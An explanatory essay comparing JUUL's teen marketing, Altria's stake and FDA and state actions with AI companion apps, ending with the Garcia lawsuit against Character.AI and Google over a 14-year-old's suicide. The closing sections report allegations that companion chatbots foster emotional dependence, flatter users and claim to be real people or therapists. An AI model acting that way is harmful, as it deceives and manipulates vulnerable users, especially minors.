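# JUUL's youth marketing as an analogy for AI companion apps

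## How JUUL spread among teenagers and why Altria bought in, 2015–2018

JUUL is a small electronic cigarette that went on sale in the United States in June 2015. Within four years it was the usual brand of most high-school students who vaped. Critics of AI companion apps fear that the same thing will happen again, with a technology company selling something hard to stop using, teenagers taking it up before their parents know what it is, and regulators acting late. An AI companion app is a chatbot built or used mainly for friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support. Character.AI and Replika are clear examples. Torney (2025), testifying to the Senate for the advocacy group Common Sense Media, also counted ChatGPT when people turn to it for emotional support. Bernstein (2026), in *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, argues that companies design these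 bots to create emotional dependence and should have to prove them safe before sale, as drug makers do. JUUL is a closer precedent than a prescription drug in one respect, because it was a consumer gadget that went on sale before any agency had reviewed it.

### A stronger, smoother e-cigarette

An e-cigarette heats a nicotine liquid into an aerosol that the user inhales. Most early models used freebase nicotine, which is alkaline and burns the throat as the dose rises, so makers typically kept to concentrations of 1% or 2%. PAX Labs, the San Francisco company that developed JUUL and separated from it in 2017, added benzoic acid to form a nicotine salt, which makes a high dose smoother to inhale. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office said in its consumer-protection suit, *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. JUUL Labs, Inc. and PAX Labs, Inc.* (2020), that the salt also raises nicotine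 in the blood about as fast as a cigarette does. The state was JUUL's opponent in court, but *Sources of awareness, perceptions, and use of JUUL e-cigarettes*, a study of adult smokers, also describes the salt as efficient at delivering nicotine and less harsh.

Each JUUL pod held 0.7 milliliters of liquid with 59 milligrams of nicotine per milliliter, or about 41 milligrams of nicotine. That concentration was up to three times that of most e-cigarettes then on sale. Jackler, a Stanford surgeon who studies tobacco advertising, told a House subcommittee that one pod provided as much nicotine as a pack of 20 Marlboros, at half the price (*The Role of the Company in the JUUL Teen Epidemic*, 2019). In Britain the company sold pods at 20 milligrams per milliliter, about a third of the American strength.

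JUUL's smoothness suited both smokers and teenagers who had never smoked. To replace cigarettes, an e-cigarette has to deliver close to a cigarette's dose of nicotine, and weaker devices often delivered too little. Teenagers who have never smoked usually cough through their first few cigarettes, and JUUL removed most of that obstacle. The company could plausibly say it had developed the nicotine salt for smokers, but the same salt made the product easier for novices to start using and harder for them to give up.

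By 2018 American buyers could choose from eight flavors, including mango, crème brûlée, fruit medley and cucumber. The device looked like a USB stick and charged from a laptop. Jackler testified that its vapor was thin enough for students to blow into a shirt or backpack in class without the teacher noticing.

### The Vaporized campaign and the social media that followed

In December 2014 an advertising agency, Cult Collective, proposed that JUUL present itself as a technology company. Its sample advertisements showed the device beside a boom box, a joystick and a 1980s mobile phone, which a middle-aged smoker would recognize. The Massachusetts complaint alleges that the company rejected this approach, sought to attract the "cool crowd", and hired an art director who worked from pictures of fashionable young people in sexually provocative poses. His campaign, "Vaporized", launched in June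 2015 with bright, playful photographs of ten models. According to the complaint, employees and board members worried that some of the models looked too young, but the company used their pictures anyway.

The Vaporized campaign ran for about a month on billboards in Times Square and appeared in *Vice*, which called itself the leading youth media company. A study of JUUL's first three years of advertising by Jackler's group at Stanford, which accompanied his testimony, identified 25 events between June and December 2015 at which the company gave out samples, most of them in New York, Los Angeles and Las Vegas. A firm that ran a sampling tour reported handing out an average of more than 5,000 samples per stop. The Stanford researchers called the imagery of these months "patently youth oriented". The models were in their twenties, so that judgment depends on how one interprets their poses and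 clothes. The internal worries that Massachusetts later alleged make the judgment much more convincing.

The most damaging allegation is that JUUL advertised on websites for children and teenagers. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, JUUL paid media buyers to place advertisements across millions of websites, including nick.com, nickjr.com, cartoonnetwork.com, teen.com and seventeen.com. The advertisements were displayed tens of thousands of times on coolmath-games.com, one of several sites where they ran that help schoolchildren with mathematics. Automated buying on that scale can put an advertisement on a children's page without anyone at the company choosing the page, so these placements are better evidence of carelessness than of a plan, although a company selling nicotine could have excluded such sites.

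JUUL's email list provides stronger evidence that its marketing reached teenagers. In 2017 a contractor checked the roughly 420,000 addresses on the list and could not match 83% of them to a record of anyone aged 18 or over. The company kept mailing the list for another year, according to the complaint. An unmatched address does not necessarily belong to a minor, but a small test by Jackler's group in July 2018 also suggests that the emails reached teenagers. Five interns aged 15 to 19 tried to buy from JUUL's website. The site correctly refused them, but all five then received welcome emails and later a discount coupon. JUUL stopped the practice when the researchers complained.

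JUUL also sent free devices to about 260 influencers between the summer of 2015 and August 2016. A marketing agency, Grit, supplied more than 150 of them, including Luka Sabbat, who was then 18 or younger and whom one magazine had called the internet's coolest teenager. A separate affiliate program paid reviewers up to 25% of net sales to new customers they sent to the JUUL site and required the reviewers to present themselves as independent. The company's own posts carried the hashtag #juul, so they appeared among users' posts. Three 19-year-old coders working for the Stanford group judged 69% of 526 sampled user posts to be youthful. The sample included only posts that showed a person or a meme, which probably raised the figure.

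JUUL also reached teenagers through talks in schools. Caleb Mintz, a New York student, told the same House subcommittee in July 2019 that a speaker connected with JUUL had assured his ninth-grade class two years earlier that the product was totally safe. The company described its school program as education against underage use. Jackler noted that critics found little in its curriculum about JUUL itself or the appeal of flavors, and JUUL dropped it.

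JUUL Labs (2018) said its mission was to improve the lives of the world's one billion adult smokers. When Massachusetts sued, Worcester Business Journal's *Healey sues vaping giant Juul* reported that the company denied ever marketing to young people. But James Monsees, one of its two founders, conceded that the Vaporized campaign was "flawed". From 2016 the company no longer used the young models in its advertising, and by the summer of 2018 its ads featured older people who had switched from cigarettes. Massachusetts eventually settled, so no court ruled on the state's allegations.

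### How many teenagers took it up

The standard measure of teenage e-cigarette use is the National Youth Tobacco Survey, a yearly federal survey of students. It defines current use as use on at least one of the past 30 days, and its headline figure covers all e-cigarette brands. Figures for JUUL's share of sales come instead from stores tracked by the research firm Nielsen.

| Year | High-school students currently using any e-cigarette | JUUL's share of tracked US e-cigarette sales |
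|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 16.0% | on sale from June |
| 2016 | 11.3% | under 5% at mid-year |
| 2017 | 11.7% | largest brand by year's end |
| 2018 | 20.8% | 71% in July, 76.1% in November |
| 2019 | 27.5% | about three-quarters |

About 3.05 million high-school students were using e-cigarettes in 2018, 78% more than the year before. In 2019, 59.1% of high-school users named JUUL as their usual brand, according to *Consumption of JUUL vs. Other E-Cigarette Brands among U.S. E-Cigarette Users*. That works out to about 16% of all high-school students, though youth vaping fell in later years.

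The link to JUUL is weaker for 2018. *Sources of awareness, perceptions, and use of JUUL e-cigarettes* cites a national survey that asked about JUUL by name and found that 6% of 15-to-17-year-olds had used it in the past 30 days. That survey and the one that found 20.8% differ in ages and method, so the gap between them isn't a meaningful measurement, but it is a reason not to attribute all of the rise to JUUL.

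### How much of this was advertising?

The timing of JUUL's growth makes it harder to blame the launch campaign, Vaporized, which was over by early 2016. High-school vaping was lower that year than the year before, and JUUL was still a minor brand. Its sales took off in 2017, when unit sales rose more than 600%, according to a fact sheet carried by the Tufts Observer that uses Wells Fargo data. Co-founder Adam Bowen argued on television in 2019 that the campaign lasted less than six months and had no effect on sales. Jackler countered by citing co-founder Monsees's boast in February 2016 that JUUL was already the fastest-growing e-cigarette company in the world. The boast is weaker evidence than it seems, because a product that starts from zero can grow very fast and still have few sales.

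JUUL kept marketing after the Vaporized campaign. The Stanford group collected 172 tweets from JUUL's account for 2015, 216 for 2016, 927 for 2017 and 1,376 for 2018, a rise that matches the timing of the surge far better than the launch does. The company had deleted much of its early social media before the researchers could gather it, so some of the apparent increase may come from missing tweets. The Massachusetts complaint also cites a study that found a strong correlation between JUUL's quarterly sales and the number of tweets about JUUL, but the correlation would look much the same if sales drove the tweets, since people tweet about things that are already popular.

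Studies of teenagers who had never vaped are more informative. Several found that those who saw more e-cigarette advertising on social media were more likely to start vaping afterward. These studies cover e-cigarettes in general, and teenagers already curious about vaping may notice more advertisements, but the findings make it hard to believe that marketing had no effect. Marketing was also not enough by itself to increase use. About 80% of middle- and high-school students saw e-cigarette advertising in 2016, according to *Exposure to e-cigarette TV advertisements among U.S. youth and adults, 2013–2019*, but use fell that year.

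Flavors alone also do not fully explain JUUL's spread, because sweet e-liquids were on sale before JUUL. In Wakefield, Massachusetts, 44.4% of high-school students gave flavor as their main reason for trying an e-cigarette or flavored cigar, and more than 65% said they would not use such products without flavors. But after JUUL withdrew mango, fruit, crème and cucumber pods from shops in November 2018, overall use rose again, and by 2019 nearly 60% of high-school vapers favored mint or menthol. The withdrawal was a weak test of removing flavors, since mint is itself a flavor and mango remained available on the company's website. It does suggest that teenagers who already had the habit would accept a substitute.

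The remaining explanations are the nicotine and the shape of the device, which set JUUL apart from its rivals. They explain well why teenagers who tried JUUL kept using it and why they could use it at school, but they do not explain the delay, because the American product had both features from launch.

Spread between friends explains JUUL's seemingly sudden growth. If each user brings in one or two others, the number of users stays almost unnoticeable for a while and then seems to explode. JUUL stopped posting on Instagram and Facebook in the United States in November 2018, but the number of posts under #juul doubled to more than half a million over the next eight months. Jackler's group, which was critical of the company, accepted that growth in 2017 and 2018 "may have been driven predominantly by viral peer to peer spread", but maintained that the Vaporized campaign had started the craze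 among trendsetters and that paid influencers had kept it going.

Most likely, advertising attracted JUUL's first teenage users, the rest started through friends, and nicotine kept them using it. Nobody can say what share of the rise in teenage use would have happened without the advertising. The evidence that JUUL courted young people is considerably stronger than the evidence that its courting caused the surge.

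### Altria's $12.8 billion

Altria, which sells Marlboro in the United States, announced on December 20, 2018 that it had paid $12.8 billion for 35% of JUUL. Hürriyet Daily News' *Altria pays $12.8 bln for minority stake in e-cigarette company Juul* reported that the price valued JUUL at $38 billion, more than double its valuation of roughly $16 billion in a private funding round that July. The new valuation was also about 29 times JUUL's $1.29 billion in sales of devices and pods in the year to August.

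Howard Willard, Altria's chief executive, presented the purchase as harm reduction for adult smokers and called it the biggest investment in the company's history toward that goal, according to Healio's *Phillip Morris' parent company invests $12.8B in JUUL* (2018). Altria also had a commercial reason to buy in, because Americans were buying fewer cigarettes each year and its own e-cigarettes had failed to catch on. CSP Daily News' *Altria* reports that on December 7, thirteen days before the deal, Altria said it would discontinue its MarkTen and Green Smoke e-cigarettes, citing their financial performance and regulations that slowed efforts to improve them. The Federal Trade Commission later alleged that Altria had left the e-cigarette market as part of its deal with JUUL, but an administrative judge dismissed the case in 2022.

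Besides money, Altria offered JUUL shelf space next to Marlboro, help with distribution, and a sales force that, according to The Moodie Davitt Report's *Altria invests US$12.8 billion to take 35% stake in e-cigarette business Juul*, covered about 230,000 stores. It also offered regulatory expertise, which JUUL needed because it would have to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to stay on the market. In return, Altria agreed not to raise its stake above 35% or, according to AlphaStreet's *Altria announces minority stake in JUUL and cost reduction plans*, sell its shares for six years. It would receive voting rights and a third of the board seats only after antitrust clearance.

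Altria must have known about the teenage problem. The government had published the 78% rise in November, and the Surgeon General declared youth vaping an epidemic in the same month as the deal. Both companies said they were committed to solving the problem. *Spinning a New Tobacco Industry* (2019), from the anti-smoking group Truth Initiative, describes the purchase as a way for the tobacco industry to reach millions of young users, most of whom had never smoked. Altria's stated reasons could explain the purchase without that motive, but in agreeing to the price, Altria did assume that regulators would let JUUL keep growing.

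In October 2019, a month after an Altria executive took over as JUUL's chief executive, Altria wrote down its investment in JUUL by $4.5 billion, citing the prospect of flavor bans. In January 2020 it wrote it down by another $4.1 billion, mainly because of mounting lawsuits. By the end of 2022 it valued the stake at $250 million, about 2% of what it had paid. In March 2023 Altria exchanged all its JUUL shares for a license to some of the company's heated-tobacco technology, and within days it agreed to buy a smaller e-cigarette maker, NJOY, for about $2.75 billion.

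## How the FDA and the states acted against JUUL, 2018–2025

When Altria bought its stake, JUUL had been on sale for three and a half years, and no agency had decided whether to allow its sale. American law required such a decision for new tobacco products, but the FDA had postponed it.

### Premarket authorization and its delay

Under the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, a company needs the FDA's permission, called premarket authorization, to sell a new tobacco product. The company applies with evidence about what the product contains, what it does to the body and who is likely to use it. FDA staff check that the application is complete enough to accept and file, and then specialists in fields such as toxicology, engineering and social science review it. If they find gaps, the agency can send a deficiency letter and the company can answer with more data. The FDA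 then issues an order granting or denying authorization. The burden of proof is on the manufacturer, as Senator Durbin's office (2025) stressed in a letter to the agency.

The company has to show that selling the product is appropriate for the protection of public health. The FDA judges this by the effect on the whole population, so an addictive and harmful product can still pass. The agency weighs the benefit to adults who give up cigarettes for the product against the risk to people, especially teenagers, who would otherwise use no tobacco.

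The 2009 act did not automatically cover e-cigarettes. The FDA extended its authority to them with a rule that took effect in August 2016, fourteen months after JUUL's launch. No e-cigarette then had authorization, and strict enforcement would have taken them all off the market, so the agency let companies keep selling existing products while they prepared applications. It first gave them two years, then in 2017 moved the deadline to August 2022. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other health groups sued, and in 2019 a federal judge in Maryland struck down the postponement and ordered companies to apply by May 2020. The deadline was later moved to September because of the pandemic. JUUL applied that July. Until then, it had been selling its products under what National Law Review's *FDA Authorizes JUUL Labs ENDS Products for U.S. Market* (2025) calls the deferred enforcement policy.

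JUUL's surge among teenagers happened entirely within this gap. Under the original deadline, the company would have had to apply for authorization by August 2018, the year of the sharpest rise in high-school vaping. The policy also gave JUUL some protection from competition, because any e-cigarette launched after August 2016 legally needed authorization first.

### From "epidemic" to authorization

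In September 2018 Scott Gottlieb, then head of the FDA, called youth vaping an epidemic. He gave JUUL and four other manufacturers 60 days to explain how they would stop it and threatened to end the deferral for flavored products. JUUL withdrew its sweet pods from shops that November, at the end of the 60 days.

A year later the FDA sent JUUL a warning letter about safety claims. A company needs a separate FDA order before it can tell customers that a tobacco product is less harmful than cigarettes, and JUUL had none. The agency relied partly on what Congress had heard that summer about JUUL's talk to a ninth-grade class. A warning letter doesn't impose a fine, but the FDA uses it to warn that one may follow.

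In January 2020 the FDA announced that it would act first against cartridges in flavors other than tobacco and menthol. The policy had little effect on JUUL, which had already stopped selling its remaining sweet flavors and mint in late 2019. Leaving disposable e-cigarettes out of the policy turned out to be a serious mistake.

The FDA's strongest action came on June 23, 2022, when it denied authorization and ordered every JUUL product off the market. The denial was based mainly on gaps in the toxicology data rather than on teenage use. The FDA (2024) explained that some of JUUL's studies gave insufficient and conflicting data on genotoxicity (damage to DNA) and on harmful chemicals that might leach from the pods into the liquid, so reviewers could not complete their assessment of the product's toxicity. The agency concluded that the company had failed to prove its case, but it did not find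 that JUUL was poisoning anyone.

The ban lasted a day before a federal appeals court granted JUUL a temporary stay on June 24 (American College of Cardiology, *FDA Update*, 2022). On July 5 the FDA suspended the order, saying that some scientific issues needed further review. In June 2024 the FDA rescinded the denial, citing new court decisions about other companies' e-cigarettes and its review of information from JUUL. This put the applications back under review without deciding them.

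On July 17, 2025, the FDA authorized the JUUL device and four kinds of pod (tobacco and menthol, each at two nicotine strengths). It had ordered the same five products off the market three years earlier, according to the list in Southern Maryland News Net's *FDA Denies Authorization to Market JUUL Products* (2022). The FDA said that JUUL had since supplied new information in answer to a deficiency letter, and that a two-year study of adult smokers showed high rates of complete switching to the authorized flavors. The agency attached marketing restrictions to limit young people's exposure. Several senators objected, and Senator Durbin's office blamed JUUL for addicting millions of children.

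By then JUUL had been on sale for ten years, and the FDA's formal decisions had not kept it off the market for any meaningful time. The pressure around those decisions had more effect, since JUUL gave up its most popular flavors while the FDA was threatening to act but had not yet issued any order.

### What the states won

State attorneys general could sue over how the company had sold JUUL without having to decide whether it should be on sale. They relied mostly on general laws against deceiving consumers. Some added a claim of public nuisance, meaning a substantial and unreasonable interference with the public's health.

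| Settlement | Main legal claims | Payment | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina, June 2021 | Unfair or deceptive trade practices | $40 million over six years | JUUL expressly denied it |
| 33 states and territories, 2022 | State consumer-protection laws | $434.9 million, or up to $472.7 million if paid over ten years | No admission in Vermont's judgment, one of the group |
| Six states and the District of Columbia, April 2023 | In New York: deceptive practices, false advertising, public nuisance, illegal sales to minors | $462 million, New York's share over eight years | JUUL neither admitted nor denied it in Colorado's judgment |
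| Minnesota against JUUL and Altria, May 2023 | Consumer protection, breach of the duty of reasonable care, public nuisance | $60.5 million over eight years | Settled before a verdict, with no admission announced |

The 2022 group's settlement is better known by a slightly higher figure, $438.5 million. Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Leads $438.5 Million Multistate Agreement With JUUL Labs* (2022) announced an agreement in principle that September, and the group's membership changed a little before the states signed. New Jersey Attorney General's *Attorney General Platkin, 33 States Announce $435-Million Settlement with JUUL Labs* (2022) gives the rounded final sum, and the Texas Attorney General gives the exact one. Los Angeles Times' *Juul to pay $440 million to settle states' teen vaping probe* (2022) put the original amount at about a quarter of JUUL's American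 sales in the previous year. The company could survive paying that amount because the payments were spread over six to ten years.

North Carolina's terms became a rough model for the other states. Many of them were aimed at practices from JUUL's early years. The North Carolina Superior Court's *Final Consent Judgment* (2021) barred JUUL from paying influencers, creating hashtags, giving away products or showing anyone under 35 in its advertising. JUUL could send marketing only to people whose age an independent service had verified, which addressed the problem with its old email list. It could advertise only where at least 85% of the audience was of legal age. On social media, it could use only Twitter, LinkedIn and YouTube, and only for testimonials by smokers aged 35 or over and non-promotional messages.

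JUUL had already given up several of the marketing practices that the judgment restricted, so those limits mainly stopped it from resuming them. The judgment also set new rules for stores. Every store selling JUUL in North Carolina had to scan buyers' identification and block sales of more than one device or 16 pods at a time. JUUL had to send secret shoppers to at least 960 stores a year, and a store that failed three times within the set periods lost its supply for three years. The shoppers were between 21 and 27, so they could find out whether a clerk checked identification but not whether the clerk would sell to a 16-year-old who had none.

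One clause let JUUL ask to skip its last two payments, totaling $4.5 million, if its compliance and the programs it paid for had contributed to a significant decline in underage use of JUUL. Because the condition covered only JUUL use, a teenager who switched to another e-cigarette brand would have counted toward the decline.

The attorneys general who settled in 2023 had seen some of that movement, and they wrote broader terms. The New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Secures $462 Million from JUUL* (2023) lists requirements to treat synthetic nicotine as nicotine and to conduct regular checks, for at least four years, at 5% of the New York stores that sell JUUL. The marketing restrictions also bind five former directors and executives, including both founders, in any nicotine business they control, so they can't avoid the restrictions by starting again under another name.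 In Colorado, the Denver District Court's *Final Stipulated Consent Judgment* (2023) required JUUL to verify that visitors to its sales website were at least 21 before they could see anything beyond a welcome page.

Minnesota was the only state to bring JUUL and Altria before a jury. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Minnesota settles lawsuit against Juul and Altria for $60.5 million* (2023), the state called 11 witnesses and showed jurors messages in which marketing executives joked about advertising flavors to underage users and called teenage customers "feens". The parties settled for $60.5 million on April 17, 2023, just before closing arguments. This was more than JUUL had earned from sales in Minnesota between 2015 and 2021. The total seems to include $2.5 million that JUUL owed only once the FDA authorized its products, because the Attorney General's *Minnesota secures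 additional $2.5 million payment from JUUL* (2025) lists that payment as an addition to $58 million.

JUUL avoided a verdict by settling, and it continued to admit no liability, including in the Alaska Department of Law's *Consent Judgment* (2025), which also resolved a claim that JUUL and Altria had conspired. The release of internal documents is therefore more important than it may seem next to the settlement money, because it lets outsiders judge evidence on which no court ever ruled. North Carolina required JUUL to open its files through a public university, the 2023 group added millions of documents and up to $5 million to maintain an archive, and Minnesota obtained Altria's papers as well.

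In December 2022 JUUL also agreed to settle more than 10,000 lawsuits. Most were over personal injuries, and others came from government bodies such as school districts. Quartz, citing Bloomberg, reported that the settlement was close to $1.2 billion. A month later a judge approved a further $255 million for customers who said they had overpaid.

### Puff Bar and the move to disposables

Teenagers had started leaving JUUL before any state settled with it. Many switched to Puff Bar, a disposable e-cigarette that came in sweet flavors and needed no separate cartridges. The FDA's January 2020 policy covered only cartridges, so Puff Bar could keep selling the kinds of flavors JUUL had just given up.

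In July 2020 the FDA told Puff Bar's maker to take the product off the market. It returned in February 2021, with the company saying that its nicotine was now synthetic, or made in a laboratory. Federal law then defined tobacco products as those made or derived from tobacco, so the FDA's tobacco rules didn't cover synthetic nicotine. By autumn 2021 Puff Bar had become teenagers' favorite brand. Congress extended the rules to synthetic nicotine in March 2022 and gave makers until May to apply for authorization, but Puff Bar still came first in that year's national survey of students. JUUL was third, used by 22% of students who vaped.

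Puff Bar has since faded too, replaced by other disposables. In 2025, 66.3% of students who vaped mainly used disposables and 64.1% had used Geek Bar, a Chinese brand, in the past month, according to the FDA's *Results from the Annual National Youth Tobacco Survey (NYTS)* (2026). JUUL was not among the top five brands. Perrone (2026) reported in *Juul gets OK to sell updated vaping device with age-gating technology* that most teenagers who still vape use disposables that the FDA has never authorized. A large American company with assets and a reputation was a much easier target for regulators than a changing set of importers.

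### Why youth vaping fell

Despite brand switching, the share of high-school students who currently vape fell from 27.5% in 2019 to 7.1% in 2025. Including middle-school students, the 2025 figure was 5.2%, or 1.44 million students. Most of those who would once have vaped did not take up another nicotine product instead. Glantz (2026), in *Pediatrics publishes 2025 NYTS results that highlight problems with FDA's permissive policy*, found that use of nicotine pouches, which users place in the mouth, doubled after 2021, but only from 0.8% to 1.7% of students. Only 1.4% smoked cigarettes.

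Seaman Jones, Cordova and Hoffmeyer (2026) note in *E-Cigarette and Nicotine Pouch Use Among Youth, United States, 2025* that only 36% of invited schools took part in the 2025 survey, and the schools that agreed may differ from those that refused. Glantz calculates that the share of young users who vape daily rose from 9.4% in 2014 to 35.4% in 2025, while the FDA puts the 2025 figure at 27.5%. Both used the same survey, so they must have counted daily use differently. Some of the rise probably comes from occasional users quitting, which raises the share of daily users even if nobody vapes more than before.

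The FDA's tobacco director credited the fall in youth e-cigarette use to the efforts of the FDA, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and others, KSL's *Teen e-cigarette use sinks to lowest level in a decade* reported. Truth Initiative's *New Federal Study Highlights Progress on Youth E-Cigarette Use* credits public education and help with quitting, including its own programs. Comparing dates is a rougher way to judge the cause, but it is less affected by self-interest.

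High-school vaping had already dropped to 19.6% in the 2020 survey, which stopped in mid-March when schools closed. This drop was almost two-fifths of the whole decline up to 2025, and neither the pandemic nor the settlements can explain it. In the preceding months, an outbreak of severe lung injuries had put more than 2,500 people in hospital, by the New York Attorney General's count. The CDC later linked most cases to an additive in illicit cannabis vapes, but the early news was about vaping in general and must have frightened many teenagers and their parents. JUUL had also stopped selling mint, by then a favorite flavor among students, and in December 2019 Congress had raised the minimum age for buying tobacco from 18 to 21.

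The new age limit probably worked by making it harder for students to get e-cigarettes from older friends. Most high-school students were already too young to buy them, but an 18-year-old at the same school could buy for them before the change. Scott Hadland, a Harvard pediatrician quoted in ABC News' *How parents can talk to their kids about vaping* (2026), says that most teenagers get e-cigarettes from friends, older peers or online sellers. But the limit took effect only weeks before the 2020 survey began, so it is unlikely to account for much of that first drop.

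The pandemic then kept students away from the friends and school bathrooms through which JUUL had spread. The 2021 survey found 11.3% of high-school students vaping, but many answered from home, and the CDC advised against comparing the result with other years. In 2022 the figure was 14.1%. It then halved in three years, while schools were open and JUUL was no longer the main brand, so limits on JUUL's own advertising can't have directly caused much of the decline. Students who reached the usual starting age during the closures and didn't start may have introduced fewer younger students to vaping. Prevention programs, some funded by settlement money, may also have helped.

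Flavor limits are the least likely explanation for the overall decline. In 2025, 89.4% of students who vaped used flavored products, most often fruit. The limits very likely helped end JUUL's dominance among teenagers, because Puff Bar replaced it soon after JUUL stopped selling the flavors that made up most of its sales. A rule covering every device might have done more, but the FDA never enforced one effectively.

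The effect of the lawsuits is harder to judge. The payments began after the steepest fall in youth use, but the investigations started in 2018, and the threat of lawsuits may have pushed JUUL to withdraw flavors and advertising early. William Tong, the Connecticut attorney general who helped lead the 2022 group of states, told the Los Angeles Times that he could not claim the deal would stop youth vaping. He made a more modest claim, which holds up well, that the states had taken a big chunk out of a former market leader.

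### The cost to adult smokers

Some public-health researchers think the campaign against JUUL went too far. Cigarette smoke is far more dangerous than e-cigarette vapor, so a smoker who switches completely is likely to benefit a good deal, and a rule that makes e-cigarettes weaker, less pleasant or unavailable may keep some people smoking. Because smokers are mostly adults and smoking kills so many of them, even a small effect on switching could outweigh a larger reduction in teenage vaping. Filter, a harm-reduction magazine whose publisher has accepted grants from JUUL, made a similar complaint about the 2022 denial in *Juul Ordered Off the US Vape Market by the FDA*. It pointed out that the FDA had no clinical evidence of an immediate hazard, which the FDA had also said.

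The best support for the argument comes from the FDA's later decisions. In August 2026 it authorized a new device, Juul2, with tobacco and menthol pods. The FDA reported that 19.9% to 34.6% of smokers using the tobacco pods had stopped smoking entirely at six weeks, compared with 28.4% to 49.3% of those using menthol. The company ran these studies, and six-week results show that many smokers can switch but not how many will stay off cigarettes. They also suggest that flavor matters to adults. The evidence for sweeter flavors is weaker. According to an FDA memo reported by ABC News, the first authorized fruit-flavored e-cigarettes were not significantly better than tobacco-flavored ones at helping smokers quit.

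The FDA's population test is meant to settle this trade-off, and the answer can change as the users change. In 2019, when teenage vaping was at its peak and JUUL was the leading brand, the case for strict limits was strong, even if they left some smokers worse off. By 2025 few teenagers used JUUL, and the same product was much easier to defend. Age checks inside the device might ease the conflict further. The fruit-flavored products work only after identity checks, pairing with a phone and repeated biometric checks, according to the FDA's *National Youth Tobacco Survey* announcement of June 2026. Perrone reported that the age lock on Juul2 is optional.

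## Companion chatbots and the claim of addictive design, 2022–2025

American law required JUUL to have FDA authorization, although it was on sale for ten years before receiving it. Companies need no such permission to release a chatbot in the United States. Character.AI, which became the most popular companion app among teenagers, opened to the public in 2022 and in 2024 faced a lawsuit over a teenager's death.

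### Character.AI and its deal with Google

Character.AI's users talk by text or voice with "characters", which are chatbots playing a part. Anyone can create a character or talk to someone else's. Characters include celebrities, anime figures, friends, lovers and therapists. The company built its own large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and produce the replies. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) explains that a character can sustain a simulated relationship over many conversations, which sets it apart from a chatbot meant mainly for answering questions.

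The company advertised its product as "AI that feels alive", according to *Counterfeit Companionship*, a critical report by the consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen. One advertisement showed several characters as real people working in an office. The report gives figures of 20 million monthly users and average use of as much as 93 minutes a day, 18 minutes more than TikTok. Axios' *Chatbot companions pose dangers to teens* (2024) reported that the minimum age was 13 in the United States and 16 in Europe, and that the company relied on users to give their real age.

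Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had helped develop large language models at Google and left because they thought it was releasing AI products too slowly. In August 2024 Google hired them back along with a fifth of Character.AI's staff and paid to license the company's technology. Press reports put the price at $2.7 billion and Common Sense Media at $3 billion. Google did not buy the company, which kept operating independently.

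Like Altria, Google was a much larger company that made a deal with a fast-growing newcomer and later became a defendant beside it. Altria owned 35% of JUUL and lost almost all of its investment when JUUL shrank, whereas Google had paid for technology and people that it could keep even if Character.AI failed. (Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).) Google therefore had less reason than Altria to want teenage use to keep growing. But Google may have been more involved in creating the product. Altria bought into a device that another company had already developed, while the plaintiff in the first major lawsuit alleged that Google had invented and first built the model behind Character.AI.

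### The Garcia case

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after about ten months of using Character.AI. He had become attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, told the ABA Journal for its article *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* that his grades had dropped and he had withdrawn from his family, who found him a tutor and a therapist. She learned about the chatbot only after his death.

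In October 2024 Garcia, a lawyer, sued Character.AI's parent company, its two founders, Google and Google's parent, Alphabet. Her claims included negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and strict product liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care (Garcia, 2024). According to Tech Policy Press, she alleged that the company knew its design would harm a significant number of minors and deliberately targeted them. She listed design failures such as missing age checks and the lack of a proper way to report problems, and objected to characters that insisted they were real people or presented themselves as therapists. In a statement released by her lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project, she warned other families about "deceptive, addictive AI technology".

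Suing over the design made sense because American law protects speech much more strongly than faulty products. The defendants argued that the First Amendment gave users a right to receive what the chatbot wrote. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed, saying she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she reasoned that the alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations possible.

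Judge Conway also kept Google in the case, partly as the alleged maker of a component and partly for allegedly aiding Character.AI. MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) reported that she dismissed the claims against Alphabet and a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. At this stage of a lawsuit, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so Judge Conway did not decide whether the app was defective or addictive.

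In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a commentary on his law blog, Goldman called the ruling extremely dangerous for the AI industry. He argued that an app's defects are inseparable from its expression, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. This objection is good against a claim about flattery, which exists only in the chatbot's words, but weak against a claim about missing age checks. Goldman thought the First Amendment ruled out mandatory age checks too, but a month later the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornography sites. He also pointed to an Illinois judge who had rejected similar claims about the game platform Roblox because calling it "addictive" seemed to be another way of calling it engaging, an argument JUUL's lawyers could not make about nicotine.

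Google and Character.AI settled with Garcia in January 2026, according to the law-journal article *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026). Families in New York, Texas and Colorado had also sued the two companies. As with JUUL, the settlement left the main allegations undecided, but JUUL's settlements also forced the release of millions of internal documents. Garcia told a Senate hearing in September 2025 that Character.AI had called some of her son's messages confidential trade secrets and that she had not been allowed to read them. The public record contains much less about what Character.AI's managers knew than about what JUUL's managers knew.

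### Who compared chatbots with JUUL

Leading critics of companion apps rarely compared them explicitly with JUUL in 2024 and 2025. Common Sense Media came closest in its campaign page *Teen Vaping*, which accused JUUL and other tobacco companies of using "the same playbook as Big Tech" to manipulate teenagers. The page likens tobacco companies to technology companies, rather than the reverse, and does not mention chatbots.

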